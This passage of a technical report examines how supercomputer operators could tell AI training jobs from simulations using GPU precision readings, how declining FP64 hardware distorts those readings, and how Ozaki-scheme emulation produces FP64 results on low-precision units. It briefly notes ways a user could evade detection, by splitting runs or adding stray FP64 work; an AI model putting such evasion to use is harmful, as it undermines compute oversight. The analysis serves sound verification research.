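The decision rule, which ignores FP32 vector work, should treat the exceptions like this:

| Job | Main arithmetic | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense solver with FP16 factorisation | 16-bit tensor | probably AI (false alarm) |
| Molecular dynamics in GROMACS or AMBER | FP32 vector | too little to classify |
| Lattice solver with 16-bit storage | FP32 vector, some FP64 | simulation, or too little to classify |
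| Force model trained in FP64 | FP64 vector or tensor | probably a simulation (missed, but small) |
| Force model trained in FP32 | FP32 vector | too little to classify |

The rule falsely flags only the dense solver as AI, but it leaves FP32 jobs undecided, so the operator needs other information about them. A cruder rule that treated every job without FP64 as AI would also flag GROMACS, one of the most common programs on scientific machines.

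If few jobs are training runs, even a fairly low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of jobs are large training runs, and that a classifier flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. Out of 10,000 jobs, 200 are large training runs and 9,800 are not. The classifier correctly flags 190 jobs and wrongly flags 980, so only about 16% of the 1,170 flagged jobs are large training runs.

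In general, if p is the share of jobs that are training, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flagged jobs that are training = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A better classifier would help, but for 90% of the flagged jobs to be training at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%. Looking only at large jobs is easier, because it raises p without changing the classifier. The next table assumes that every large training run passes the size threshold.

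| Jobs examined | Other jobs left | Correct flags | False alarms | Flagged jobs that are training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 9,800 | 190 | 980 | 16% |
| Jobs on more than one node | 1,470 | 190 | 147 | 56% |
| Jobs on several hundred GPUs or more | 294 | 190 | 29 | 87% |
| The same, with 30% false alarms | 294 | 190 | 88 | 68% |

The second row keeps 15% of the other jobs, in line with March 2025 data from Perlmutter, where about 85% of jobs used a single node. The third row keeps 3%, which is only an assumption. The last row covers the case where large simulations set off more false alarms than small ones, which is plausible because a team that needs thousands of chips has the most to gain from rewriting its code for low precision, as the Gordon Bell winners did.

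The total number of operations is a better measure of size than the number of chips, because a benchmark can occupy a whole supercomputer for a short time. At its HPL-MxP speed, El Capitan would need 69 days without a break to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the prize-winning code would need 206 days on LineShine. HPL-MxP runs finish far sooner, and few simulations get an entire leading machine for months.

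A user could split a training run into smaller jobs to avoid attention. If a fifth of the 200 runs fell below the threshold this way, the classifier would flag 152 instead of 190, and the overall detection rate would drop from 95% to 76%. The proportion of flagged jobs that are training would hardly change, at 84%, so the operator couldn't tell from the flags that runs were missing. Adding up the work of each account or project over several months would catch many of these runs.

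Adding up jobs by project also makes false alarms easier to handle. The calculation treats every job as a separate case, but a research group may run the same code hundreds of times a month. If the code uses FP16 refinement, the classifier will probably flag every run for the same reason. The operator can ask about the code once, check the answer, and look again only if the readings change. Flags on a long training run are not independent either. Under Perlmutter's 48-hour limit, a 90-day run appears as at least 45 jobs with nearly the same precision mix, so flags on all 45 are little better evidence than a flag on one.

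## The decline of FP64 hardware in new accelerators

A classifier also has to account for the type of chip, because an activity reading depends on how fast each circuit is. The native FP64 speed of NVIDIA's chips rose for years but has stopped rising, while low-precision matrix units keep getting faster. AMD cut FP64 matrix speed in one recent generation and plans to raise it sharply in a chip for scientific users.

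### Peak rates by chip

The table gives the vendors' peak rates in trillions of operations per second, excluding the speed-up for matrices in which half the entries are zero. The last column is the BF16 rate divided by the fastest native FP64 rate.

| Chip | FP64 vector | FP64 tensor | BF16 tensor | FP8 tensor | BF16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | none | 16 |
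| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 40 | 40 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 56 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,250 | 4,500 | about 1,700 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026), preliminary | 33 | 33 | 4,000 | about 16,700 | 121 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 81.7 | 163.4 | 1,300 | 2,610 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 78.6 | 78.6 | 2,500 | about 5,000 | 32 |
| AMD MI430X (2027), projected | 288 | not given | not given | not given | perhaps 8 |

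A few of these figures are uncertain. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) puts the B200 at 37 instead of 40. The FP8 rate for Rubin is Lockwood's total for a rack, 1.2 exaflop/s, divided by the rack's 72 GPUs. Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale* (2025), which AMD sponsored, lists an FP8 rate of 4,600 for both the MI355X and the slower MI350X. The MI355X figure is probably a misprint, since twice its BF16 rate would be 5,000. AMD's page for the MI430X gives an FP4 rate of 9,200 but no BF16 rate. If BF16 runs at a quarter of the FP4 speed, as on the MI355X, its ratio to FP64 would be about 8.

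NVIDIA also advertises 200 trillion FP64 operations per second for Rubin, but this is the rate for matrix products emulated on the low-precision units. Native FP64 matrix speed halves from the H100 to Rubin, but it appears to triple in Hardwareluxx's *Blackwell-Hardware in der Auslieferung* (2026), which lists Rubin's emulated rate in the same column as the H100's native 67 trillion.

AMD's comparisons with Rubin use only native FP64. AMD (2026) claimed in May that its MI430X would be more than six times as fast as Rubin, based on an April projection of over 200 trillion operations per second against Rubin's 33 trillion. By July, AMD had raised the projection to 288 trillion, or 8.7 times Rubin's speed. Both projections are engineering estimates of peak vector speed for a chip that AMD expects to sell in 2027, so nobody outside the company can check them yet. On large matrix products, where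 Rubin can use emulation, the MI430X's projected speed is only about 1.4 times Rubin's.

### Why chipmakers cut FP64

FP64 multipliers take up far more space than BF16 ones. Even the AMD-sponsored paper, which argues strongly for native FP64, lists extra silicon area as the hardware's one drawback.

AMD designed two chips in the same generation for different uses, the MI430X for science and the MI455X for AI. The MI455X can perform 40,300 trillion FP4 operations per second, 4.4 times as many as the MI430X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26, touts native double-precision* (2026). The chips may also differ in size and power, so differences in FP64 hardware may not explain the whole gap.

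Energy use is another reason for the decline of FP64 hardware, because lower-precision numbers take less energy to move and multiply. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon describe energy as a limiting factor for both AI data centres and supercomputers.

Matrix units save energy in a different way, by doing more work per instruction. According to Bayraktar's figures for an older 45-nanometre process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its operands uses about 30 picojoules. This is 20 times the energy of a single FP16 multiply-add, but only about a quarter of the energy of a matrix instruction. The difference explains why chipmakers favour tensor cores over vector units, but not why they removed FP64 from the tensor cores, since an FP64 matrix instruction would spread the overhead in the same way.

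The main reason for the decline is probably demand. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI market has grown very quickly while demand for FP64 in large supercomputers has stayed flat. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon call scientific computing a niche that depends on hardware made for much larger markets, and say vendors are understandably reluctant to optimise for it.

The decline in FP64 hardware makes FP64 performance more expensive for scientific users. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* estimated chip prices and divided them by peak FP64 speed. Each trillion FP64 matrix operations per second cost about $291 on an H100 and $875 on a B200, compared with $138 on AMD's MI300X.

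According to Hardwareluxx, NVIDIA also argues that more FP64 units would bring little benefit, because matrix operations dominate many modern scientific programs and memory speed is often the bottleneck. Domke and colleagues surveyed scientific benchmarks and found that few used GEMM, which gives little support to the claim about matrices.

The argument that memory speed limits FP64 programs is stronger, but it applies less well to Rubin than to earlier chips. FP64 work on Perlmutter had a broad peak near 2 operations per byte of memory traffic. An H200 moves at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a program at that ratio can do at most 9.6 trillion FP64 operations per second, well below the chip's limit of 33.5 trillion. Rubin moves 22 trillion bytes per second but has no more FP64 throughput than an H200. If programs can use about 80% of that memory speed, as on the A100, any program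 that does more than about 1.9 FP64 vector operations per byte will be limited by the FP64 units rather than by memory.

### The vendors' plans

After nearly eliminating native FP64 in the B300, NVIDIA restored it in Rubin to roughly the H100's vector speed. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) presented Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera processors, as a platform for both simulation and AI, with native FP64 for simulations that need the highest accuracy. A rack of 144 GPUs offers 0.005 exaflop/s of native FP64 and more than 7 exaflop/s for AI, about 1,400 times as much.

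In November 2026 NVIDIA announced another chip, Rubin HPC, for release in 2028. It will have special hardware for fetching scattered data and more than 50,000 CUDA cores (NVIDIA's name for the basic arithmetic units outside the tensor cores), compared with 28,672 in the ordinary Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not say whether the chip shifts resources back towards native FP64. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) reports that Dan Ernst, who runs supercomputing at NVIDIA, has spoken of native FP64 matrix capability in the company's scientific hardware. If FP64 speed rose only in proportion to the number of cores, Rubin HPC would reach about 58 trillion FP64 operations per second, a fifth of the speed projected for the MI430X.

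AMD calls FP64 "foundational for scientific discovery" and promises to keep building it into hardware, but its MI355X has less than half the FP64 matrix speed of the older MI300X. ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий* reports that some scientists worry AMD could lose interest in specialised FP64 chips because AI chips earn more.

Large customers still want FP64. In the paper that AMD sponsored, Scott Atchley of Oak Ridge National Laboratory says that more than 99% of the lab's applications need more than 32-bit precision to get a correct answer. He also says one ran 10% faster after its developers stopped converting some FP32 data to FP64 unnecessarily, so even codes that need FP64 may use more of it than they have to.

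AI may also create some demand for FP64. Darío Gil, the US under secretary of energy for science, told HPCwire that the heads of AMD and NVIDIA had assured him they would continue to support it, according to ServerNews' *Американская «Миссия Генезис» будет во многом полагаться на «ненастоящие» FP64-вычисления*. His department uses FP64 simulations to generate examples, trains a neural network on them, and runs the network in place of the simulations, often 10 to 100 times faster. One project would then produce both simulation and training jobs, so an operator could not classify it from a few of them.

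### Where native FP64 will remain

Public laboratories have ordered both kinds of chip:

| Machine | Location | Main GPU | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, United States | MI355X | running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, United States | MI430X | 2028 |
| Alice Recoque | France | MI430X | not stated |
| Herder | Germany | MI430X | not stated |
| Doudna | NERSC, United States | Rubin | not stated |
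| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Rubin | 2027 |
| Mission, Vision and Veritas | Los Alamos, United States | Rubin | not stated |

The MI430X machines will have by far the most native FP64 per chip. AMD expects Alice Recoque to exceed one exaflop/s on the HPL benchmark. Even if every chip ran at its peak native FP64 speed, reaching one exaflop/s would take about 3,500 MI430X chips or 30,000 Rubins.

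Los Alamos, by contrast, chose Rubin GPUs for Mission, which will simulate nuclear weapons. Mission will have 2,160 of them, according to Hardwareluxx. Their combined native FP64 peak is about 0.07 exaflop/s. Lux has 0.317 exaflop/s from just over 4,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). FP64 speed was evidently not the only consideration, even for weapons simulations.

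Perlmutter and Doudna both belong to NERSC, but thresholds that suit Perlmutter may not suit Doudna, even if users run the same programs on both. Doudna's Rubin GPUs have 3.4 times the FP64 vector speed of Perlmutter's A100s but 13 times the BF16 speed.

Several new European machines will use NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the B300. Their FP64 speeds differ about thirtyfold, so an operator has to know which chip a machine contains. Older machines with plenty of FP64 capacity will also stay in use for years. None of the ten fastest systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list uses Blackwell or Rubin, although the list ranks systems by FP64 performance, which favours other chips.

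### How scarce FP64 changes the readings

Suppose a simulation sustains 10 trillion FP64 operations per second on a B200. The FP64 units are busy 25% of the time. On a B300 they are busy all the time, and the simulation takes about 7.7 times as long. The FP64 reading has quadrupled, although the program is the same and the chip completes far fewer operations each second. (This assumes that the FP64 field reaches 1 at the B300's much lower peak rate, which an operator should confirm with a test program.)

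A program that depends on memory speed gives equally uneven readings. The next table assumes 2 FP64 vector operations per byte and 80% of each chip's peak memory speed:

| Chip | Peak memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | FP64 vector activity |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 5.3 | 10% |
| MI430X, projected | 23.3 | 13% |
| H200 | 4.8 | 23% |
| A100 | 1.555 | 26% |
| B200 | 8 | 32% |
| Rubin | 22 | 100% |
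| B300 | 8 | 100% |

A fixed 20% threshold, which KempnerPulse uses for FP64, would therefore miss this simulation on the AMD chips, which have the most FP64 hardware. On the B300, the simulation would easily exceed the threshold while running at about a tenth of the speed that the memory allows.

On accelerators with little FP64 hardware, busy time and the share of operations can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a workload is training or simulation. For example, a climate simulation that uses a neural network to estimate the effect of clouds might do 10 trillion FP64 operations on the vector units and 100 trillion BF16 operations on the tensor cores in each time step.

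| Chip | FP64 busy time | BF16 busy time | Low-precision share of busy time | Low-precision share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.29 s | 0.10 s | 26% | 91% |
| B200 | 0.25 s | 0.04 s | 15% | 91% |
| Rubin | 0.30 s | 0.03 s | 8% | 91% |
| B300 | 7.7 s | 0.04 s | 0.6% | 91% |

The decision rule proposed earlier uses busy time, with cut-offs of 10% and 90%. Under this rule, the job would count as a simulation on a Rubin or a B300, but on an H100 or a B200 the operator would have to ask the user about it. If the same cut-offs were applied to operations instead, the job would count as AI on all four.

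Training runs can become harder to recognise as well. Suppose a language model trains in BF16 on a B300 with tensor activity of 0.45, or about 1,000 trillion operations per second, and a minor part of the program does 0.1 trillion FP64 operations per second. Only one operation in 10,000 is in FP64, but this is enough to raise FP64 activity to 0.08. The low-precision share of busy time falls to 85%, and the rule classes the job as doubtful. On an H100, the same amount of FP64 work would raise FP64 activity by only 0.003. It is unclear how much stray FP64 arithmetic real training runs contain, so an operator would have to measure some. A dishonest user could deliberately add this much FP64 work using almost no extra power.

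An operator can remove the differences between chips by converting each reading to operations and calculating how long an H100 would have needed for them. The low-precision share is then 26% for the climate job on every chip and more than 99% for the training run on the B300. The minimum activity for classifying a job also has to change, because a B300 with its FP64 units fully busy does work that would occupy an H100's vector units for only 4% of the time.

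A limit on the total number of low-precision operations needs no such adjustment, because FP64 operations do not count toward it. However, a verifier who wants to rule out hidden training must also consider how much training a developer could do in FP64. Ten thousand B300s running at their FP64 peak for a year could do only about 4 × 10²³ operations, which is negligible compared with the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Ten thousand MI430X chips could do about 9 × 10²⁵. A verifier could therefore no longer assume that FP64 is too slow for a large training run on machines like Discovery.

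Few users would accept a simulation that takes 7.7 times as long. Some will move to a machine with more native FP64, and others will rewrite their code for FP32, which the decision rule ignores. Developers whose programs consist mainly of large matrix products can emulate FP64 instead. The FP64 units may then be idle during a simulation while the low-precision tensor cores are busy, so a low FP64 reading is much weaker evidence of AI on a B300 than on an A100.

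## How low-precision units produce FP64 results

FP64 emulation splits FP64 numbers into small pieces, multiplies the pieces and combines the products, as people do in long multiplication on paper. An INT8 tensor core multiplies only 8-bit integers, but it adds the products in 32 bits, so these steps are exact as long as the sum fits in 32 bits.

Iterative refinement corrects a rough answer, whereas emulation aims to give every matrix product about FP64 accuracy from the start. Dan Ernst of NVIDIA said of emulation to The Register, "it's still FP64. It's not mixed precision" (TechBriefly, 2026). NVIDIA's software uses methods based on one that Katsuhisa Ozaki of the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan published with colleagues in 2012.

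### Ozaki scheme I

To multiply matrix A by matrix B, Ozaki scheme I goes through four steps:

1. Scale each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, so that the largest entry in each is just below 1. This changes only exponents and loses no digits.
2. Write the scaled entries in fixed point, without exponents of their own, and cut each into s slices of about 8 bits. A becomes s matrices of small whole numbers, and so does B.
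3. Multiply slices of A by slices of B on the tensor cores.
4. Shift each product to its place value, add up the products in high precision and undo the scaling.

The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 2¹⁴ in size, so a 32-bit sum can hold about 2¹⁷ (131,000) of them without overflowing. Longer sums must be computed in parts.

Decimal numbers cut into two-digit slices show how the pieces fit together. For 2345 × 6789, the slices are 23 and 45, and 67 and 89:

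| Slices | Product | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 67 | 1,541 | 10,000 | 15,410,000 |
| 23 × 89 | 2,047 | 100 | 204,700 |
| 45 × 67 | 3,015 | 100 | 301,500 |
| 45 × 89 | 4,005 | 1 | 4,005 |

The contributions add up to 15,920,205, the exact result. Leaving out the smallest contribution avoids a quarter of the multiplications and gives 15,916,200, an error of 0.025%.

With more slices, the saving approaches half. Multiplying every slice of A by every slice of B takes s² matrix products. Slice i of A times slice j of B has a place value of 2^(−8(i + j − 2)) relative to the leading product, so products with a large i + j hardly affect the result. The usual shortcut keeps only those with i + j ≤ s + 1. That leaves s products for the leading slice of A, s − 1 for the next, and so on down to one:

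s + (s − 1) + … + 1 = s(s + 1)/2

Seven slices therefore take 28 products instead of 49. The largest omitted products have a place value of 2⁻⁵⁶, while FP64 rounds at about 2⁻⁵³. Omitting them still loses some accuracy, because there are several products of that size. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) calls the short version the fast mode and the full set of s² products the accurate mode.

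An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and a sign, so seven 8-bit slices are just enough. Simple implementations need eight because they store a sign in every slice, which leaves only seven bits for digits. The method in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, an NVIDIA paper (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by carrying into the next higher slice. For example, 123 × 256 + 200 does not fit in signed 8-bit slices because 200 is above the maximum of 127. Carrying 1 rewrites the number as 124 × 256 − 56, which fits. Using seven slices instead of eight reduces the number of products from 36 to 28, or by 22%.

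### Ozaki scheme II

In *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), Ozaki and two colleagues introduced a method that uses remainders instead of slices. It divides each number by several small numbers, called moduli, and keeps the remainders. The moduli must be pairwise coprime, meaning that no two share a factor greater than 1. Remainders stay small however large the original numbers are, and a program can multiply and add them in place of the originals.

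The sum 23 × 17 + 12 × 5 is one entry of a small matrix product. With the moduli 7, 9 and 11, the calculation looks like this:

| Modulus | Remainders of 23, 17, 12 and 5 | Sum of products | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2, 3, 5, 5 | 2 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 31 | 3 |
| 9 | 5, 8, 3, 5 | 5 × 8 + 3 × 5 = 55 | 1 |
| 11 | 1, 6, 1, 5 | 1 × 6 + 1 × 5 = 11 | 0 |

According to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, exactly one whole number from 0 to 692 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 0 when divided by 7, 9 and 11. The range ends at 692 because 7 × 9 × 11 = 693. The program finds the number using three fixed multipliers, 99, 154 and 441. Each leaves a remainder of 1 for its own modulus and 0 for the other two. The answer is 3 × 99 + 1 × 154 + 0 × 441 = 451.

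The product of the moduli has to be larger than the answer. With only 7 and 9, whose product is 63, the remainders 3 and 1 would give 10, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. If answers can be negative, the product has to be more than twice their largest absolute value.

For real matrices, the program scales the entries by powers of two, drops any fraction that remains, and takes remainders for each modulus. It then multiplies the matrices of remainders once per modulus on the tensor cores and rebuilds each entry of the result. Dropping the fractions is the main source of error. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (2026) analyses how large the error can be in the method's accurate mode, which uses one extra matrix product to choose better scale factors.

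INT8 units allow moduli up to 256, starting with 256, 255, 253 and 251. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have up to 106 bits, and Uchino and colleagues calculate that at least 14 moduli are needed to cover that range. This takes 14 matrix products, half as many as scheme I needs with seven slices. The advantage grows with precision, because doubling the number of bits roughly doubles the number of moduli but nearly quadruples the number of slice products.

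In practice, both schemes need more than the minimum. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) gives 8 to 11 slices for scheme I, which makes 36 to 66 products, and 15 to 19 products for scheme II.

### From INT8 to FP8

INT8 suits both schemes because slices and remainders are whole numbers. But NVIDIA has cut the INT8 speed of its newest chips because AI developers increasingly use FP8 and FP4. The table uses chip specifications from Uchino and colleagues, in trillions of operations per second. Dividing a chip's rate by the number of matrix products in scheme II gives the maximum speed of FP64 emulation, not counting the time for other work.

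| Chip | INT8 rate | Limit with 14 INT8 products | FP8 rate | Limit with 36 FP8 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4,500 | 321 | 4,500 | 125 |
| B300 | 150 | 11 | 4,500 | 125 |
| Rubin | 250 | 18 | 17,500 | 486 |

On Rubin, INT8 emulation could not even reach the chip's native FP64 speed of 33 trillion operations per second.

FP8 needs more products because some of its eight bits hold an exponent, which emulation doesn't use. The usual layout, E4M3, can represent consecutive whole numbers only from −16 to 16. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, used it for scheme I on a consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5060 Ti. FP64 accuracy then takes 11 slices and 121 products, or 66 products with the shortcut.

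FP16 slices can hold more digits than FP8 slices, but this advantage shrinks as sums get longer. A longer sum needs more room in the accumulator, so each slice has to be shorter. Mukunoki calculates that FP16 needs 49 products when each entry of the result sums 1,024 terms, and 81 when it sums 16,384. FP8 needs 121 in both cases. On a chip that runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, 121 FP8 products take as long as about 60 FP16 products, so FP8 is slower for the shorter sums and faster for the longer ones.

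Mukunoki also removed the FP64 instructions from the rest of the program. Slicing and adding up normally need a small amount of FP64 arithmetic, and he replaced it with 32-bit and 64-bit integer operations. A program can therefore produce FP64 results on a chip with no FP64 circuits.

Scheme II doesn't transfer directly to FP8. Remainders between −16 and 16 would limit the moduli to 32, and there are too few coprime numbers that small to cover even FP32 accuracy. Uchino and colleagues solved this in March 2026 by splitting each remainder into two FP8 numbers. With 16 as the base, 100 becomes 7 × 16 − 12 and 85 becomes 6 × 16 − 11. Multiplying them piece by piece would take four products. A trick called the Karatsuba method needs only three:

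- high parts: 7 × 6 = 42
- low parts: (−12) × (−11) = 132
- sums of the parts: (7 − 12) × (6 − 11) = 25

The middle term is 25 − 42 − 132 = −149, and the result is 42 × 256 − 149 × 16 + 132 = 8,500. Giving the two parts opposite signs keeps their sum small enough for FP8. For some of the moduli, Uchino and colleagues chose square numbers, such as 1,089 = 33². With 33 as the base, the term containing the product of the high parts is a multiple of the modulus and drops out, leaving three products. With larger moduli, only 12 are needed, for a total of 36 FP8 products.

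Using FP4 instead of FP8 would be slower on Rubin. Each FP8 product would take three FP4 products, so FP4 would have to be more than three times as fast as FP8 to save time, and it is only twice as fast.

ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* reports that NVIDIA has since found another solution, a new integer format on Rubin called TI16. According to the article, TI16 holds values from −2,047 to 2,047, and NVIDIA's software uses it for both Ozaki schemes. The rule that gives 14 moduli for INT8 would give only nine for TI16. The article gives no TI16 rate, so its speed relative to FP8 is unclear.

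### Measured speeds

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, tested scheme II on three GPUs with square matrices of different sizes. The researchers all work for AMD, which promotes native FP64 as a reason to buy its chips, but they used software from the Japanese group that developed the method. The GB300 contains a GPU from the same generation as the B300. Speeds are in trillions of FP64 operations per second, counting only the operations in the original matrix product, not the many more that the tensor cores perform. The INT8 tests used 16 moduli and the FP8 tests used 12.

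| Chip and method | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X, native | 38 | 66 | 69 | 66 |
| MI355X, INT8 | 6.7 | 66 | 124 | 134 |
| B200, native | 27 | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| B200, INT8 | 7.7 | 74 | 131 | 127 |
| B200, FP8 | 6.1 | 44 | 64 | 67 |
| GB300, native | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GB300, INT8 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| GB300, FP8 | 4.6 | 31 | 64 | 74 |

On the MI355X and B200, emulation is several times slower than native FP64 for small matrices and two to four times faster for large ones. The GB300 has so little FP64 hardware that emulation is faster even at a matrix size of 1,024. For the largest matrices, FP8 emulation on the GB300 is 67 times faster than its native FP64. Still, INT8 emulation on the GB300 never reaches the native FP64 speed of a B200.

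Uchino and colleagues measured almost the same speeds on a B200 at size 16,384: 137 to 138 with INT8 and 61 to 65 with FP8. Their model of the running time explains why size matters so much. For n × n matrices and 16 INT8 moduli, it simplifies to:

time ≈ 32n³ / R + 236n² / b

R is the sustained INT8 rate and b is the sustained memory speed. The n³ term covers the matrix products, and the n² term covers converting the numbers and rebuilding the result. With the B200's measured INT8 rate of about 3,000 trillion operations per second and an assumed memory speed of 4 trillion bytes per second, the model predicts 140 trillion FP64 operations per second at size 16,384. The matrix products take about 75% of the time at that size, but only 16% at size 1,024, where starting so many separate products also adds a delay that the model leaves out.

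AMD's theoretical limits for FP8 are less reliable than its measurements. Świrydowicz and colleagues divide the B200's ratio of FP8 to FP64 speed by 12, the number of moduli, to get a maximum speedup of 9.4 times. But each modulus takes three FP8 products, so the limit is about 3.1 times. The measured speedup of 1.85 times is much closer to this corrected limit.

The shape of the matrices also matters, though the two groups disagree about how. Świrydowicz and colleagues report that only the inner dimension, the number of terms in each sum, affected the speedup for rectangular matrices. On the B200, Uchino and colleagues found that emulation was slower than native FP64 for a result with 1,024 rows and columns, at every inner dimension they tried. With 4,096 rows and columns, INT8 emulation was faster than native FP64 once the inner dimension exceeded 1,024. ServerNews reports that Nicholas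 Malaya of AMD complained to HPCwire that emulation is slower than native FP64 when matrices are not square. The data from Uchino and colleagues partly support him, since emulation can be slower for long, thin matrices but is not necessarily slower for rectangular matrices that are large in every dimension.

Emulation also loses more speed than native FP64 when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the small fixed blocks that tensor cores process. A matrix of size 4,097, for example, leaves some blocks mostly empty. On the MI355X, this reduced native speed by less than 5% but could reduce emulated speed by more than 25%, because the waste recurs in each of the 12 or 16 products.

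### How NVIDIA chooses the number of slices

Fixed-point emulation can give badly wrong results because all the entries in a row of A, or in a column of B, share one scale. Suppose a row of A contains 1 and 2⁻⁶⁰, and a column of B contains 1 and 2⁶⁰. The correct result is 1 × 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ × 2⁶⁰ = 2, and native FP64 returns 2. An emulation that keeps 55 bits below the largest entry rounds the 2⁻⁶⁰ in the row and the 1 in the column to zero, because each is 2⁶⁰ times smaller than the largest entry in its row or column. Both products are then zero, so the emulation returns 0.

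Schwarz and colleagues prevent this by estimating how many extra bits each product needs. For one row and one column:

extra bits = largest exponent in the row + largest exponent in the column − largest exponent among the products of paired entries

In the example this is 0 + 60 − 0 = 60 bits, plus one for safety. With the 53 bits of an FP64 number, the emulation needs 114 bits. A forum thread, *Nvidia and fp64?*, quotes NVIDIA's rule for converting bits to slices: add one for the sign, divide by eight and round up. This gives 15 slices, which require 120 matrix products, more than four times the usual 28.

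If the column held 2⁶⁰ first and 1 second, the large entries would be multiplied together and the formula would give zero. Seven slices would then be enough, because the other product, 2⁻⁶⁰ × 1, is far too small to affect an FP64 result of about 2⁶⁰.

Checking every pair of entries would take about as many steps as the multiplication itself. NVIDIA's program therefore groups the entries into blocks and compares only the largest and smallest exponents in each. The estimate can be too high, which wastes time, but never too low. Before each matrix product the program makes three checks:

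1. If either matrix contains an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as 0/0), it uses native FP64.
2. Otherwise it estimates the extra bits and works out the number of slices.
3. If that many slices would make emulation slower than native FP64, it uses native FP64. If not, it emulates.

The checks run on the GPU and take less than 10% of the running time. In tests with seven slices, Schwarz and colleagues measured speedups over native FP64 of up to 2.3 times on a GB200, which has B200-generation GPUs, and 13.2 times on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation and server card with little FP64 hardware.

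They also tested the method inside a larger calculation, QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones and helps solve systems of equations. On the RTX Pro 6000 it ran up to 3.7 times faster than with native FP64 and was just as accurate. A version fixed at seven slices was a little faster, but its error grew with matrix size. Most of the matrix products used eight or nine slices, so each required 36 or 45 low-precision products instead of 28. Emulation therefore needed more computation here than benchmarks with seven slices suggest.

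The accuracy tests are convincing for ordinary matrices. With random entries between 0 and 1, the emulated product met the strictest of three standard accuracy grades at every size, without switching to native FP64. James Demmel and colleagues designed a harder test, with a wide range of exponents, that can detect fixed-point arithmetic. NVIDIA's method passes it only because it switches to native FP64 when it runs out of bits. The accuracy guarantee therefore depends on having FP64 hardware. On a GB300, a program that often triggered this switch would lose most of the benefit of emulation.

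### Emulation in cuBLAS

Most users use emulation through cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix products and related routines. NVIDIA added FP64 emulation with scheme I to cuBLAS in version 13.0 Update 2 of CUDA, its programming toolkit. The Shibaura Institute announced on 30 September 2026 that CUDA 13.4 added scheme II. According to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、芝浦工大発の計算手法をCUDAに採用* (2026), scheme II works on GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, with Rubin support as a preview for developers. cuBLAS chooses between the schemes automatically.

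On a B200, the new version reaches up to 175 trillion FP64 operations per second for real numbers, well above the speeds in the table. For complex numbers, which are common in quantum physics, it reaches 295 trillion. ServerNews attributes part of this to a new method that computes a complex product with two multiplications instead of the conventional four.

When NVIDIA first announced the feature, Bayraktar described it as opt-in. A user can turn it on either in the code or with an environment variable, which is set outside the program. The setting applies to other libraries that call cuBLAS, so a simulation can start using emulation without changing its own code. NVIDIA reports that BerkeleyGW, the materials code in the Perlmutter tests, kept the accuracy of native FP64 at the default setting. Fixing the precision at 55 bits made it even faster, with errors its users accept.

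Even with a proof about the method, the software can contain errors. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* describes a fault that could produce a wrong result when a program stored the output separately from the matrix it was adding to and the two had different memory layouts. The fault dated from CUDA 13.0 Update 2, which introduced FP64 emulation, and NVIDIA corrected it in a patch for CUDA 13.4 Update 1.

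### AMD's objections

In January 2026, Ernst told The Register that emulation had been at least as accurate as FP64 tensor hardware in NVIDIA's own research and its studies with partners. According to ServerNews's account of the article, Malaya disputed that this holds in every case. He said that emulation did well in some benchmarks but was not ready for widespread use in real simulations. His main objection was that emulation works best on well-conditioned problems, such as the HPL benchmark, and starts to fail on ill-conditioned ones in fields such as materials science and combustion.

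Later AMD work, which Malaya co-authored, does not support the objection in that form. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10¹⁷ and found that, with enough slices or moduli, the emulated and native products agreed equally well at every condition number. An ill-conditioned system still magnifies any error in a matrix product, including the rounding errors of native FP64.

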